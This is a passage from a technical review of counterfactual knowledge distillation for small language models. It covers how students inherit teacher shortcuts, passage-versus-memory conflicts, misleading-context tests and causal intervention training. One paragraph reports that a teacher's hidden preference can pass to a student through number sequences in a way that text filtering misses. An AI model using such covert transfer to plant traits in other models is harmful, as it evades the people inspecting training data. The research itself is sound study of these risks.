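where $H$, the Hausdorff distance, is the furthest that any point on either boundary lies from the other boundary. Small edits make $d$ small, and pairs spread along the whole boundary make $\varepsilon$ small.

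The assumption in step 5 is much stronger than it looks. Suppose inputs are single numbers, the teacher switches from "no" to "yes" at 0, and the only pair is −0.1 and 0.1. The edit size is 0.2, and the pair covers the teacher's whole boundary. If the student switches to "yes" at 0.05 and back to "no" at 5, it agrees with the teacher on both members of the pair, but one of its boundaries is 5 away from the teacher's. The theorem still holds, but only because the student's coverage gap of 4.95 raises the bound to 5.15.

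A shortcut is an extra boundary in the student. For example, a student that takes the word "horror" as a sign of a bad review has a boundary between "a fine film" and "a fine horror film", where a better teacher has none. If no pair changes the word "horror", the student can match the teacher on every pair and keep the shortcut. This is close to Joshi and He's objection that a set of edits teaches little about the features nobody edited. An experimenter could roughly check before training how well a set of pairs covers the teacher's boundary, but not the student's, which doesn't exist until training is over.

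Coverage is also hard to achieve on the teacher's side. A budget of eight examples gives four pairs, and four crossings can't come near every part of a boundary in a space with thousands of dimensions. The straight lines in the proof are another idealisation, since no sentence lies halfway between "loved" and "hated".

The proof applies to any two examples with different predictions, edited or not. Ordinary favourable and hostile reviews also form pairs, though they are much further apart than a review and its edited version. As a dataset grows, neighbours with opposite labels get closer together and cover more of the boundary, so edits should add less.

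### Eight examples and 512

The experiments fit that expectation. Hamman and colleagues tested CoD on five sentiment datasets and on CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. CoD and the baseline trained on the same total number of examples, but half of CoD's were edits and all of the baseline's were originals.

For a DeBERTa student with 44 million parameters, CoD raised average accuracy from 66.5% to 73.7% with eight examples. With 512, both methods averaged 85.9%. For a Qwen2.5 student with 500 million parameters, CoD was 3.0 points ahead with eight examples and 0.6 points behind with 512. Results with eight examples vary a lot between runs. On SST2, a set of short film-review extracts, the standard deviation over five runs was 4 to 6 points. But the gains with few examples recur across most datasets and both model families.

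A draw at 512 examples still means that 256 originals with their edits did as well as 512 originals. That saving matters less to anyone who has the teacher's full training set, which for SST2 contains 67,349 examples, because they could use it to distil the student too. CoD would be more useful to someone who has the teacher but not its training data.

Hamman and colleagues then removed the soft labels to see how much of the gain depended on them. These are the accuracies on SST2, in per cent.

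| Training | 8 examples | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 55.3 | 69.7 | 79.1 | 81.5 |
| Labels only, with edits | 61.3 | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.2 |
| Soft labels | 61.7 | 75.7 | 84.8 | 89.9 |
| Soft labels, with edits | 71.9 | 82.1 | 85.3 | 89.2 |

With eight examples, edits raised accuracy by 6 points even without soft labels. With 32, they raised it by 6.4 points with soft labels and 0.4 without. Replacing the teacher's probabilities with random numbers sharply reduced accuracy with 16 or more examples, and edits then made little difference. So for most sample sizes, the teacher's probabilities matter more than the edits do.

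These experiments measured accuracy on ordinary test sets. They didn't measure agreement between student and teacher or the distance between their decision boundaries, although the theory is about both. Hamman and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals may also reduce a student's reliance on spurious correlations, because each pair highlights what changes the label. Testing this would require data in which those correlations don't hold.

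### From a sentence to a passage

When a model answers questions from a passage, an answer has no single opposite, so Kehelella and Dutta's method, COFFEQA, chooses a new answer first and then changes the passage to support it. For example, if the question asks who captains Richmond Football Club and the passage names Trent Cotchin, COFFEQA would choose a different name and then edit the passage to make that person the captain.

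1. GPT-4o-mini classifies the answer as a person, place, organisation, date or number. Cotchin is a person.
2. It proposes a different answer of the same type that is close to the original, such as another Richmond player, Jack Riewoldt.
3. It rewrites the passage so that Riewoldt is the captain, and leaves everything else alone.
4. The teacher checks the new passage, as described below.
5. The student trains on the question with both passages, using the dataset's answer for the original, the new answer for the edit, and the teacher's soft labels for both.

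This gives a sharper contrast than most of the generated questions in the previous section. The question stays the same and the two passages differ in a name, so a student has to read the name to get both right. The method works only for questions whose answers are names, dates or similar items.

The check in step 4 combines two quantities. *Answer agreement* is the F1 word overlap between the teacher's answer and the intended one. The *contextual loss ratio* compares the teacher's loss on the intended answer with and without the passage. With $q$ for the question, $c'$ for the edited passage and $a'$ for the new answer, the validity score is

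$$\frac{L(a'\mid q,c')\,/\,L(a'\mid q)}{\text{answer agreement} + \delta}$$

where $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A low score is good, and Kehelella and Dutta accept edits that score 0.3 or less.

Suppose the teacher's loss on "Jack Riewoldt" is 1.2 with the edited passage and 6.0 without it, a ratio of 0.2. If the teacher also answers "Jack Riewoldt", agreement is 1, the score is 0.2 and the edit is accepted. If it answers "Jack Graham", only one of the two words is right, so agreement is 0.5, the score is 0.4 and the edit is rejected.

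Because the score uses a ratio, it favours answers to which the teacher assigns a low probability without the passage. A more plausible captain might have a loss of 1.5 without the passage and 0.6 with it. The teacher would then predict the intended answer more confidently than it predicted Riewoldt, but the edit would fail because the ratio is 0.4. The prompt in step 2 encourages the opposite by asking for an answer close to the original.

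Validation seems to help, since unchecked edits generally produced smaller gains than checked ones, especially with 32 to 128 examples. On TriviaQA, the gains were largest at thresholds of 0.2 to 0.3 and negligible at 0.1, the strictest threshold.

### COFFEQA's results

Kehelella and Dutta distilled T5-Large (770 million parameters) into T5-Base (220 million), and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 into the 1.5-billion-parameter version. They used five datasets (Natural Questions, SQuAD, NewsQA, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and budgets of 16 to 256 examples. As with CoD, half of COFFEQA's examples were edits. In the out-of-domain test, students trained on Natural Questions answered questions from DROP (which involves numbers), DuoRC (film plots) and RelationExtraction (facts from Wikipedia).

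The table shows F1 averaged over datasets and budgets. In the rows marked "teacher's answers", the student learned to reproduce the answer the teacher generated, without soft labels.

| Student and training signal | Originals only | COFFEQA |
|---|---|---|
| T5, soft labels | 66.42 | 69.27 |
| T5, teacher's answers | 68.63 | 70.52 |
| Qwen2.5, soft labels | 66.21 | 67.72 |
| Qwen2.5, teacher's answers | 67.16 | 67.88 |
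| T5, soft labels, out-of-domain | 53.35 | 54.52 |
| Qwen2.5, soft labels, out-of-domain | 57.09 | 57.77 |

COFFEQA has the higher average in every row, though its out-of-domain lead is only about a point. It also did better on test passages in which the experimenters had replaced the answer with another of the same type. Kehelella and Dutta highlight the result for T5 on TriviaQA at a setting of 32, where COFFEQA gained 8.77 points of exact match and 9.98 of F1. They also compared thresholds for the validity score on TriviaQA.

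The baseline beat COFFEQA in some settings, mostly with Qwen2.5 and 16 examples. There it led on all three out-of-domain sets (58.88 against 58.11 on average) and, in exact match, on Natural Questions, SQuAD and HotpotQA. COFFEQA kept a small lead in the five-dataset average mainly because it scored 4 points higher on NewsQA. CoD gained most with the fewest examples, so one would expect the opposite result if the two methods worked in the same way.

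For T5, F1 agreement between student and teacher rose from 68.51 to 71.50, almost exactly as much as F1 against the correct answers did. This is weak evidence that the student copies the teacher because, as Stanton and colleagues noted, a more accurate student agrees more often with an accurate teacher anyway.

### The examples the baseline had to learn from

Kehelella and Dutta chose the training examples by the teacher's *margin*, the gap between the log-probabilities of its two most likely tokens, averaged over the answer. If those tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the margin is $\ln(0.5/0.4) \approx 0.22$. If they have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05, it is 2.89. The baseline trained on the $k$ examples with the smallest margins, where the teacher was least confident. COFFEQA took the $k/2$ examples with the smallest margins and added their edits.

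An appendix to the same paper shows that these are the worst examples to choose. Kehelella and Dutta sorted each dataset by margin, split it into thirds and distilled a student on 100 originals from each third, without any edits. Students trained on the lowest third averaged 56.94% exact match, compared with about 67% for those trained on the other two thirds.

The main results point the same way. These are T5's exact-match scores, in per cent, averaged over the five datasets.

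| Training | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals, soft labels | 61.88 | 60.82 | 54.83 | 56.07 | 55.56 |
| COFFEQA, soft labels | 63.36 | 64.20 | 62.93 | 59.67 | 59.49 |
| Originals, teacher's answers | 61.77 | 61.19 | 61.37 | 61.15 | 62.06 |
| COFFEQA, teacher's answers | 64.81 | 64.70 | 64.50 | 64.54 | 64.06 |

With soft labels, the baseline did 6 points worse with 256 examples than with 16. More data should help a student, so these examples seem to have hurt it. COFFEQA's scores also fell from 32 examples upwards, though by less.

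The 67% is comparable with COFFEQA's scores only if the two experiments match. Both use standard distillation and average exact match over the same five datasets, and the 100 examples used in one fall between the budgets of 64 and 128 used in the other. The appendix doesn't name the model, but it was probably T5. T5's baseline scored 54.83% and 56.07% at those budgets, close to the 56.94% for the lowest third, while Qwen2.5's scored 59.13% and 58.51%. The F1 scores also fit T5 (65.39 for its baseline at 128 examples, 65.99 for the lowest third).

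If so, 100 easier originals beat COFFEQA by about 4 points at a budget of 64 and 7 points at 128, without GPT-4o-mini or a validity score. The conclusion would hold even if the model was Qwen2.5, because COFFEQA's average never exceeds 64.81% for either student, whatever the budget or training signal. Kehelella and Dutta report no baseline with randomly chosen examples, which is what most people would try first. CoD's experiments used random samples, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

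The results show that edits make a bad set of examples less harmful. Since COFFEQA uses half as many originals as the baseline, its students at 32 examples should have had roughly the same originals as the baseline students at 16, plus the edits. In this comparison, the edits raised soft-label scores by 2.1 to 4.8 points. Adding the same number of further low-margin originals changed the baseline's score by between −6.0 and +1.2 points.

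Part of this benefit might come from the edits being easier. An edit is accepted only if the teacher gives the intended answer, so accepted edits are presumably examples the teacher answers with fairly high confidence. COFFEQA's algorithm also drops an original whose edit fails, which may remove some confusing originals that the baseline keeps. Training a student on $k/2$ difficult originals and $k/2$ easy ones would show whether edits have any benefit that easy examples don't. The threshold results count somewhat against this explanation, because the strictest filter should keep the clearest edits but produced almost no gain.

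It is less clear why low-margin examples do harm. The teacher may be unsure because a question is ambiguous or its official answer is wrong. The student then gets two conflicting targets, the official answer and the teacher's probabilities. Students that learned only the teacher's own answers had a single target, and their scores stayed level as the budget grew. That fits the conflict explanation but doesn't prove it, because this training also drops the soft labels. The harm from low-margin examples is hard to reconcile with the logistic-regression argument for CoD, which implies that examples near the boundary are the most valuable. That argument assumes that the teacher's probabilities are the true ones and that the student has the same form as the teacher, and neither assumption holds here.

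### Copying a boundary with its shortcuts

Everything so far assumes that the student should copy the teacher's boundary. If the teacher relies on a shortcut, its boundary is partly in the wrong place, and a student that copies it perfectly has the same fault. Hamman and colleagues acknowledge that a student may inherit its teacher's inaccuracies and biases.

The pairs don't prevent this, even when the labels are balanced. In the earlier example of yes/no questions containing "ever", a teacher that leans towards "yes" whenever it sees the word might give "yes" a probability of 0.95 on an original whose answer is "yes", and 0.40 on the edited version, whose answer is "no". The prediction flips, so the pair passes CoD's check. On a similar pair without "ever", the teacher's probabilities for "yes" are 0.95 and 0.05. Each pair has one "yes" label and one "no" label, but the teacher's average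 probability for "yes" is 0.675 with "ever" and 0.5 without it. A student can only match those probabilities by treating "ever" as a reason to say "yes".

How much of the lean gets through depends on the weight $\alpha$. For a single example, the student minimises the standard loss with the probabilities

$$p_S = \frac{e_y + \alpha\,p_T}{1+\alpha}$$

where $e_y$ puts all the probability on the label $y$. *PCoreSet* (2025), a paper on distilling vision-language models, derives the same kind of mixture of true label and teacher bias. With CoD's $\alpha$ of 20, the label counts for less than 5% of the target, and the student's average for "yes" on the "ever" pair is 0.67. COFFEQA weights the two parts equally, which gives 0.59. Both leave the student leaning towards "yes".

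The check can hide a stronger shortcut. If the teacher also answers "yes" to the edited question, the edit fails and the student never sees the pair, even though its label contradicts the shortcut. In DISCO, one model filtered the edits and the student learned only the labels. In CoD and COFFEQA, the same teacher filters the edits and supplies the soft labels, so its systematic errors affect both.

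Following CoD's formal definition of a counterfactual, the closest input that flips the teacher's prediction, would make the problem worse. If deleting "ever" flips the prediction, the question without "ever" is the counterfactual, and the student gets a reversed label for a question whose answer hasn't changed. In practice, GPT-4o selects an edit meant to change the meaning, which gives some protection.

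Soft labels can pass on many of a teacher's peculiarities. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), teachers memorised labels drawn at random from three classes, so students had no rule to discover. Students that learned from the soft labels on some of the inputs still got about 50% of the held-out labels right. Students without soft labels got about 30%, no better than guessing.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that a teacher's preference for a particular animal can pass to a student through sequences of numbers. In one version, the student wrote the numbers and the teacher supplied only its probabilities as soft labels. The preference transferred even between models of different sizes and architectures, and more consistently than when the teacher wrote the numbers. Leaving the animal names out of the loss weakened the effect but didn't remove it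 when teacher and student were the same model. An experimenter therefore can't count on filtering out a bias by inspecting the text. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) argues from statistical theory that a student trained to match a teacher's outputs can keep the teacher's errors even when data is abundant.

The most direct evidence on shortcuts in language tasks comes from *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* by Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025). They distilled BERT and T5 models of several sizes on natural language inference and on judging whether two questions mean the same thing, and also ran experiments on images. Some teachers were trained in the ordinary way and others with methods designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts. The out-of-domain tests contain examples on which shortcuts fail.

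Averaged over text and images, students scored 5.1 points below their teachers on ordinary tests and 7.3 points below on out-of-domain tests. The paper also reports a difference of 12.7 points in the gap between the two tests, which doesn't follow from these figures. A larger teacher didn't reliably help. For the smallest students with ordinary training, replacing a medium teacher with a base-sized one widened the gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points.

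A small student could do worse out of domain just because it is small, so Cheng and colleagues compared distilled students with students of the same size that had no teacher. The distilled students did slightly better on ordinary tests and about the same out of domain. Distillation therefore improved accuracy mainly where shortcuts still work, as one would expect if students were learning shortcuts from their teachers. But students usually agreed with their teachers less out of domain. A student that had copied its teacher's shortcuts exactly would have kept agreeing with it there, so some of the students' shortcuts were probably their own.

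The best remedy in that study was to train both teacher and student on data filtered or balanced to weaken shortcuts, which cut the students' shortfall to 2.3 points on ordinary tests and 5.4 points out of domain. CoD and COFFEQA, by contrast, apply their edits only to the student, after the teacher has been trained.

Stereotypes are a less direct example. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that models distilled from a reasoning teacher gave stereotyped responses to 10.50% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.91% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. The paper suggests that distillation passes on or amplifies the teacher's associations. But it compares the distilled models with other models rather than with the teacher, so a side effect of the training could also explain the difference.

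Copying a teacher closely can also protect a student from shortcuts, provided the teacher doesn't rely on them. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026) planted shortcuts in the images used for distillation. Simple methods produced students that were nearly random on the test images, while a method that also trained the student to match how the teacher reaches its predictions kept performance high. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) uses small specialist teachers to steer larger students away from shortcuts. In both papers, the teacher is supposed to correct for shortcuts in the student's data. CoD and COFFEQA, however, train their teachers on the full dataset from which the student's examples come, so those teachers could have learned the same shortcuts.

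One partial remedy is to ignore the teacher where its judgement doesn't depend on the input. *When Teachers Mislead* does this for students that write their own responses. At each token, it measures how much the student's and teacher's log-probabilities differ, then deletes the prompt and measures again. If the difference is large but hardly changes, the teacher's preference probably reflects a habit of phrasing, and the loss skips that token. For students that handle images and text, this raised the average score on tests of visual understanding from 50.5 to 54.0. COFFEQA's loss ratio makes a similar comparison with and without the passage, but only for the new answers, so the teacher's ungrounded judgements about the originals still reach the student.

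## Following the passage or recalling the answer

In COFFEQA's edited passage, Jack Riewoldt captains Richmond. A student model that remembers Trent Cotchin as captain from pretraining can answer "Cotchin" without using the passage. That answer is wrong for the edited passage but correct for the original, which names Cotchin. An ordinary reading test therefore can't detect when a model recalls the answer instead of reading it. Recall does the most harm when the facts have changed since the model was trained and only the passage is up to date.

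### Swapping the name in the passage

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test of whether a model follows the passage or recalls the answer. The paper's software picks questions whose answer is a person, place, organisation, date or number, then replaces every mention of the answer in the passage with a random answer of the same type from elsewhere in the dataset. For example, one question asks who the US fought in World War I. In the original passage, the US declared war on Germany in April 1917. Replacing "Germany" with "Taiwan" makes "Taiwan" the correct answer, so a model that still answers "Germany" hasn't followed the passage.

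The test covers only questions that the model got right with the original passage. If $p_o$ is the share on which it keeps the old answer and $p_s$ the share on which it gives the new one, the memorisation ratio is

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

If a model keeps the old answer on 20 of 100 questions, switches to the passage's new answer on 50 and says something else on 30, its ratio is 20/70, or 29%. The ratio leaves out the 30 other answers, although they are failures too. In one such failure, the passage had been changed to give "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" (The Crazy Chicken), and the model answered "the oiled bird".

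T5 models trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the new answer more than half the time. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the recall ratio rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion, so a teacher is probably more prone to recalling answers than its smaller student. Recall also increased when the training passages were less relevant, presumably because a model gains little from reading passages that often lack the answer.

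Longpre and colleagues then added altered passages to the training data, making it about a quarter larger. The table shows the effect in per cent.

| Test questions | Memorisation ratio | Exact match, original passages |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 29.5 → 2.6 | 70.9 → 64.9 |
| New, answer seen in training | 27.1 → 1.9 | 62.7 → 64.2 |
| New, answer not seen in training | 1.5 → 0.0 | 32.9 → 40.0 |
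| NewsQA | 9.3 → 0.6 | 21.4 → 25.8 |

Recall nearly vanished after the change. Before the change, the ratio was 27.1% for answers the model had seen in fine-tuning and 1.5% for the others, which suggests that much of the recall came from fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

Accuracy rose most where the ratio was already close to zero, which is odd if the gain came from making the model rely less on recalled answers. One explanation is that the ratio leaves out questions the model originally got wrong. When the right answer never appeared in training, any answer the model recalls from training must be wrong, and learning to answer from the passage would fix some of those errors. The extra data may also have helped.

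### One answer from the passage, one from memory

Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *DisentQA*, trained T5 models to give two answers to each question, one from the passage and one from memory. The original example might ask which country borders both Belarus and Romania, with a passage about Ukraine. The training set contains up to four versions of it:

| Passage | Answer from the passage | Answer from memory |
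|---|---|---|
| Original | Ukraine | Ukraine |
| "Brazil" in place of "Ukraine" | Brazil | Ukraine |
| None | Unanswerable | Ukraine |
| Random, on another subject | Unanswerable | Ukraine |

They also trained models that give only the answer from the passage. The table shows the results for the 11-billion-parameter models, in per cent. The last column shows how often the model correctly declined to answer when given a random passage.

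| Training examples | Original passages | Swapped | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only, one answer | 79.3 | 66.8 | – |
| With swapped names, one answer | 80.7 | 79.6 | – |
| With empty and random passages, one answer | 80.8 | 69.3 | 27.7 |
| All four, one answer | 78.3 | 85.0 | 99.3 |
| All four, two answers | 78.1 | 84.9 | 99.5 |

Training on both swapped names and unanswerable examples worked much better than training on either alone. The second answer made no difference to how well the model followed the passage, so anyone who only wants a student to do that can leave it out.

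The "memory" answers do not all come from memory. With no passage, 31% of them were correct. With an original passage, they matched the passage answer 94% of the time, so the model must often have taken them from the text. With a swapped passage, they matched only 18% of the time. The model seems to copy the passage when the text appears genuine and depart from it when a name seems out of place, as when a passage says that Brazil borders Belarus.

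This would also explain why the model did better on swapped passages than on original ones. Neeman and colleagues suggest that it may recognise the altered text as slightly unnatural. Training and test used the same kind of swap, so some of the 84.9% may reflect skill at spotting names that don't fit the text.

Random passages have a similar weakness, because a model can decline whenever the subject of the passage doesn't match the question. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) warns that models can learn such shortcuts when the answerable and unanswerable examples come from mismatched sources. Its benchmark tests each question once with a supporting passage and once with a non-supporting one, to check whether the model switches between answering and declining. Most of the 39 models tested were strongly biased towards answering.

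### COFFEQA's students and their teachers

COFFEQA's training edits should be harder to spot, because a language model picks a similar name and adjusts the rest of the passage to fit. Kehelella and Dutta tested their students with random swaps like those of Longpre and colleagues. These are average F1 scores for standard distillation with soft labels.

| Student and test passages | Originals only | COFFEQA |
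|---|---|---|
| T5, original | 66.42 | 69.27 |
| T5, swapped | 66.72 | 69.55 |
| Qwen2.5, original | 66.21 | 67.72 |
| Qwen2.5, swapped | 49.23 | 53.55 |

Kehelella and Dutta call the scores on swapped passages "F1 agreement", but the scores measure overlap with the new correct answer, not with the teacher's answer.

The T5 results don't show that COFFEQA improves reading. The student trained on original passages scored no lower when the names were changed, so it had no recall problem to fix, and COFFEQA raised its score by the same 2.8 points on original and swapped passages. Qwen2.5 did have a recall problem. Its score fell by 17.0 points on swapped passages without COFFEQA and by 14.2 points with it, so COFFEQA removed about a sixth of the loss.

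The teachers falter on this test too. The table shows their exact match in per cent on original and swapped passages.

| Teacher | Natural Questions | SQuAD | NewsQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large | 74.90 → 67.94 | 79.64 → 79.75 | 73.19 → 66.38 | 67.38 → 58.32 | 77.19 → 65.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.46 → 69.78 | 83.91 → 79.35 | 75.65 → 66.23 | 73.48 → 31.47 | 79.34 → 64.13 |

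On TriviaQA, the Qwen2.5 teacher lost 42 points, probably because the larger model already knows the answers to many quiz questions. Badly made passages can't explain most of the drop, because the T5 teacher lost only 9 points on the same test.

A student that copied this teacher perfectly would also score 31.47% on swapped TriviaQA passages, but with 64 training examples, the student trained on originals scored 34.33% and the COFFEQA student scored 39.51%. The students may have done better because smaller models remember less. COFFEQA also discards any edit that the teacher doesn't follow, so its student trains on the teacher's soft labels only for edited passages that the teacher answered correctly.

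### When distillation strengthens recall

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, measured what happens to this shortcut during distillation. Their student models answer questions about scientific papers. For each test question, the researchers changed the one fact in the paper that determines the answer and updated any other mentions of it. The results below are percentages for a Qwen3 student with 4 billion parameters and a teacher with 30 billion.

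| Training | Accuracy, original paper | Accuracy, edited paper | Kept the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 |
| Correct answers | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 |
| Teacher's rationales | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 |
| On-policy distillation with paired papers | 51.9 | 42.7 | 25.9 |

In the first four rows, every gain on the original papers comes with a loss on the edited ones. The last column covers only questions each student first got right, so its rows aren't strictly comparable. The student kept old answers most often where it had favoured them before distillation. On-policy distillation raised the share of kept answers by about 5 points in the quarter of questions with the weakest prior preference and by 20 points in the quarter with the strongest.

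Xu and colleagues' remedy, in the last row, trains on each question with two papers that support different answers and adds a loss on the pair. Let $s(a\mid d)$ be the student's average log-probability per token for answer $a$ given paper $d$. With $a_0$ supported by $d_0$ and $a_1$ by $d_1$, the extra loss is

$$\max\big(0,\ 0.2 - s(a_0\mid d_0) + s(a_1\mid d_0)\big) + \max\big(0,\ 0.2 - s(a_1\mid d_1) + s(a_0\mid d_1)\big)$$

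A student that ignores the paper has the same preference for $a_0$ over $a_1$ in both halves. If that preference is $\delta$, the loss is at least $(0.2-\delta) + (0.2+\delta) = 0.4$, so only a student whose preference depends on the paper can have a loss below 0.4.

The teacher's guidance alone didn't teach the student to follow edited papers, so training also needed a loss on the answers. Adding the edited papers to on-policy distillation without this loss gave an accuracy of about 38.5% on them, no better than leaving them out. An ordinary cross-entropy loss on the answers raised this to about 40.9%, and the paired loss raised it to 42.7%. Across two datasets and two student sizes, the full method recovered 54–66% of the accuracy on edited papers that the students had lost in distillation, so they still followed the edits less well than before.

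The teacher's input also matters. When that input identified the words in the paper that determine the answer, ordinary on-policy distillation reached 60.6% on original papers and 52.6% on edited ones. This method requires someone to mark those words in advance.

Training on unedited passages can also teach a model to follow the passage it is given. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) puts an ordinary, relevant passage before each training response and applies the loss only to the response. On questions chosen to expose models that ignore the passage, three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 12 to 21 points higher with this method than when trained without passages.

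### Copying a name and using a fact

A model can answer "Taiwan" by copying whatever follows "declared war on". Longpre and colleagues also tested a RoBERTa model that can only select words from the passage. Its memorisation ratio was necessarily close to zero, because "Germany" was no longer in the passage. A low ratio therefore shows only that a model takes its answers from the text, which it could do just by copying names.

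A question that combines the altered fact with something the model already knows is a better test of understanding. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example of which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. The model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the tower is in Paris.

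One study tested GPT-4o on yes/no questions about causes. For example, the model was told that heavy rain makes deserts expand and asked whether heavy rain would help cacti grow. When the premise contradicted what the model knew, its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing, and fine-tuning on 160 worked examples helped only slightly. Fine-tuning helped much more when the premise was merely new, as when rain makes a boy called Timmy eat his vegetables and the question is whether rain improves his health. Accuracy on those questions rose from between 60% and 75% to about 90%. GPT-4o is now an old model and much larger than the students discussed here, but nobody has tested students trained on swapped names with such questions. The swaps never require a student to combine the passage with what it already knows, so there is little reason to expect them to teach that skill.

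### The price of following a false passage

Xu and colleagues caution that following the evidence doesn't make a model more truthful when the evidence is false. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, measured this risk in three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Each question came with five passages, one with a planted wrong answer and none with the right one. For the question of who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", for example, "Anne Archer" replaced "Tami Lynn". The prompt told the models to decline if the passages didn't contain enough information. The models answered 41.6% of the questions when a passage contained the planted answer, compared with at most 1% when the passages contained no answer at all.

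Across all the prompts and checks that Setiawan tried, 59.6% of the answers repeated the planted name and 4.3% were correct. The models could recall few of the correct answers, since they got only 12% of these questions right without any passages. They also had no special training to follow a passage, and such training would presumably make them repeat the planted name more often.

A false passage can also override facts that a model has learned. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.4% to 22.4% when a false statement came before the question. True statements also lowered accuracy, though by less, so part of the drop is due to distraction. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found that all 31 models it tested were more likely to give the false answer after a fluent passage that elaborated the false claim than after a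 bare statement of it. That may be one reason why models seemed more likely to stick with recalled answers in 2021, when the test passages were changed only by swapping a single name.

Larger models are not necessarily better at resisting misleading prompts. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), resistance fell slightly from 27.6% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 24.1% for one with 14 billion parameters, though most of the effect there came from misleading worked examples. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had models turn lists of facts into sentences. The models reproduced false facts almost as faithfully as true ones, with a difference of 0.05 on a five-point scale.

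Learning to rely on passages can also weaken a model's memory. The models in *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* gradually lost knowledge they had learned earlier. *Search From the Start* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in a model that learned during pretraining to look things up. It was better at giving the answer its evidence supported, especially when that evidence had been altered, but worse at answering without evidence.

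As a safeguard, Setiawan had each model answer once with the passages and once from memory, and decline if a confident remembered answer contradicted the passages. This cut the share of questions with misleading passages that the models answered from 41.6% to 13.3%. But with good passages, the models declined half of the questions they had been getting right, because their remembered answers were often confident and wrong, or the two answers differed only in wording. A second check, which used another model to look for contradictions between the passages and the remembered answer, was about as safe and lost 31% of those correct answers. It failed when the remembered answer and the false passage were wrong in the same way.

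## Swapping internal activations between inputs

An experimenter can edit the passage a model reads and check its answer, but this doesn't reveal the steps in between. The experimenter can change one of those steps directly by copying activations from one run of the model into another, as with the two passages about the humming woman. If the teacher and the student respond alike to the same swap, they probably compute the answer in similar ways.

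### Adding three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. Suppose the network adds $x$ and $y$, stores the sum in certain activations, and then adds $z$. Given (1, 2, 3), it outputs 6. Given (4, 5, 6), the same activations should hold 9. If the experimenter copies those activations from the second run into the first, the first run's output should become 9 + 3 = 12.

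These numbers make a poor test, because a network that adds $y$ and $z$ first would also output 12 (11 + 1). Copying from (7, 5, 4) instead gives different outputs for the two orders of addition.

| What the copied activations hold | Answer for (1, 2, 3) after the swap |
|---|---|
| $x + y$ | 12 + 3 = 15 |
| $x + z$ | 11 + 2 = 13 |
| $y + z$ | 9 + 1 = 10 |
| The whole sum | 16 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 |

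A teacher and a student may both add perfectly on ordinary sums but give different answers, such as 15 and 10, when internal activations are swapped between inputs. The swap reveals a difference that ordinary sums would miss, and the gap between the two answers can be used to train the student.

The last row of the table shows the advantage of swapping over probing, which trains a small extra model to predict a quantity from the activations. A probe can find $x + y$ in activations that the network never uses, but swapping those activations would leave the answer at 6.

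In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it added three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, perfectly. They could swap each number separately up to layer 4 of the model's 12 layers, but at layer 11 they could swap only the total. Between those layers, $x + y$ fitted better than the other partial sums, but swapping it gave the predicted answer for only some of the inputs.

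### Training on swaps

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) turned the test into a training method called interchange intervention training. A researcher writes a short program for the task and chooses which of the network's activations should hold each of the program's variables. Training makes the same swap in the program and the network, then adjusts the network so that its output moves closer to the program's. If the loss reaches zero, every such swap has the same effect in both.

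Their smallest example is a network that should output "true" only when both of its inputs are true. It has two units, one for each input, and outputs "true" if their values add up to more than 1. Each unit also picks up 0.05 from the other's input. When only the first input is true, its unit holds 0.45. When only the second is true, its unit holds 0.5. When both are true, the units hold 0.5 and 0.55, which add up to 1.05. The network is right on all four inputs. But copying the 0.45 into the run where only the second input is true gives a sum of 0.95, so the output is "false" even though both units now stand for "true". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail this way, and a single training update on one swap corrected them all.

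Training on edited inputs doesn't necessarily have this effect. On a set of artificial inference problems, the researchers edited examples by replacing a phrase in one sentence pair with the phrase from another, then used the program to label the results. BERT trained on these edits answered the problems perfectly but agreed with the program on very few swaps. BERT trained on swaps scored nearly 100% on both the problems and the swaps. This is good evidence that the two kinds of training teach different things, but weaker evidence that the model trained on edits lacked the intended step, because it may have carried out that step in activations that the researchers didn't swap.

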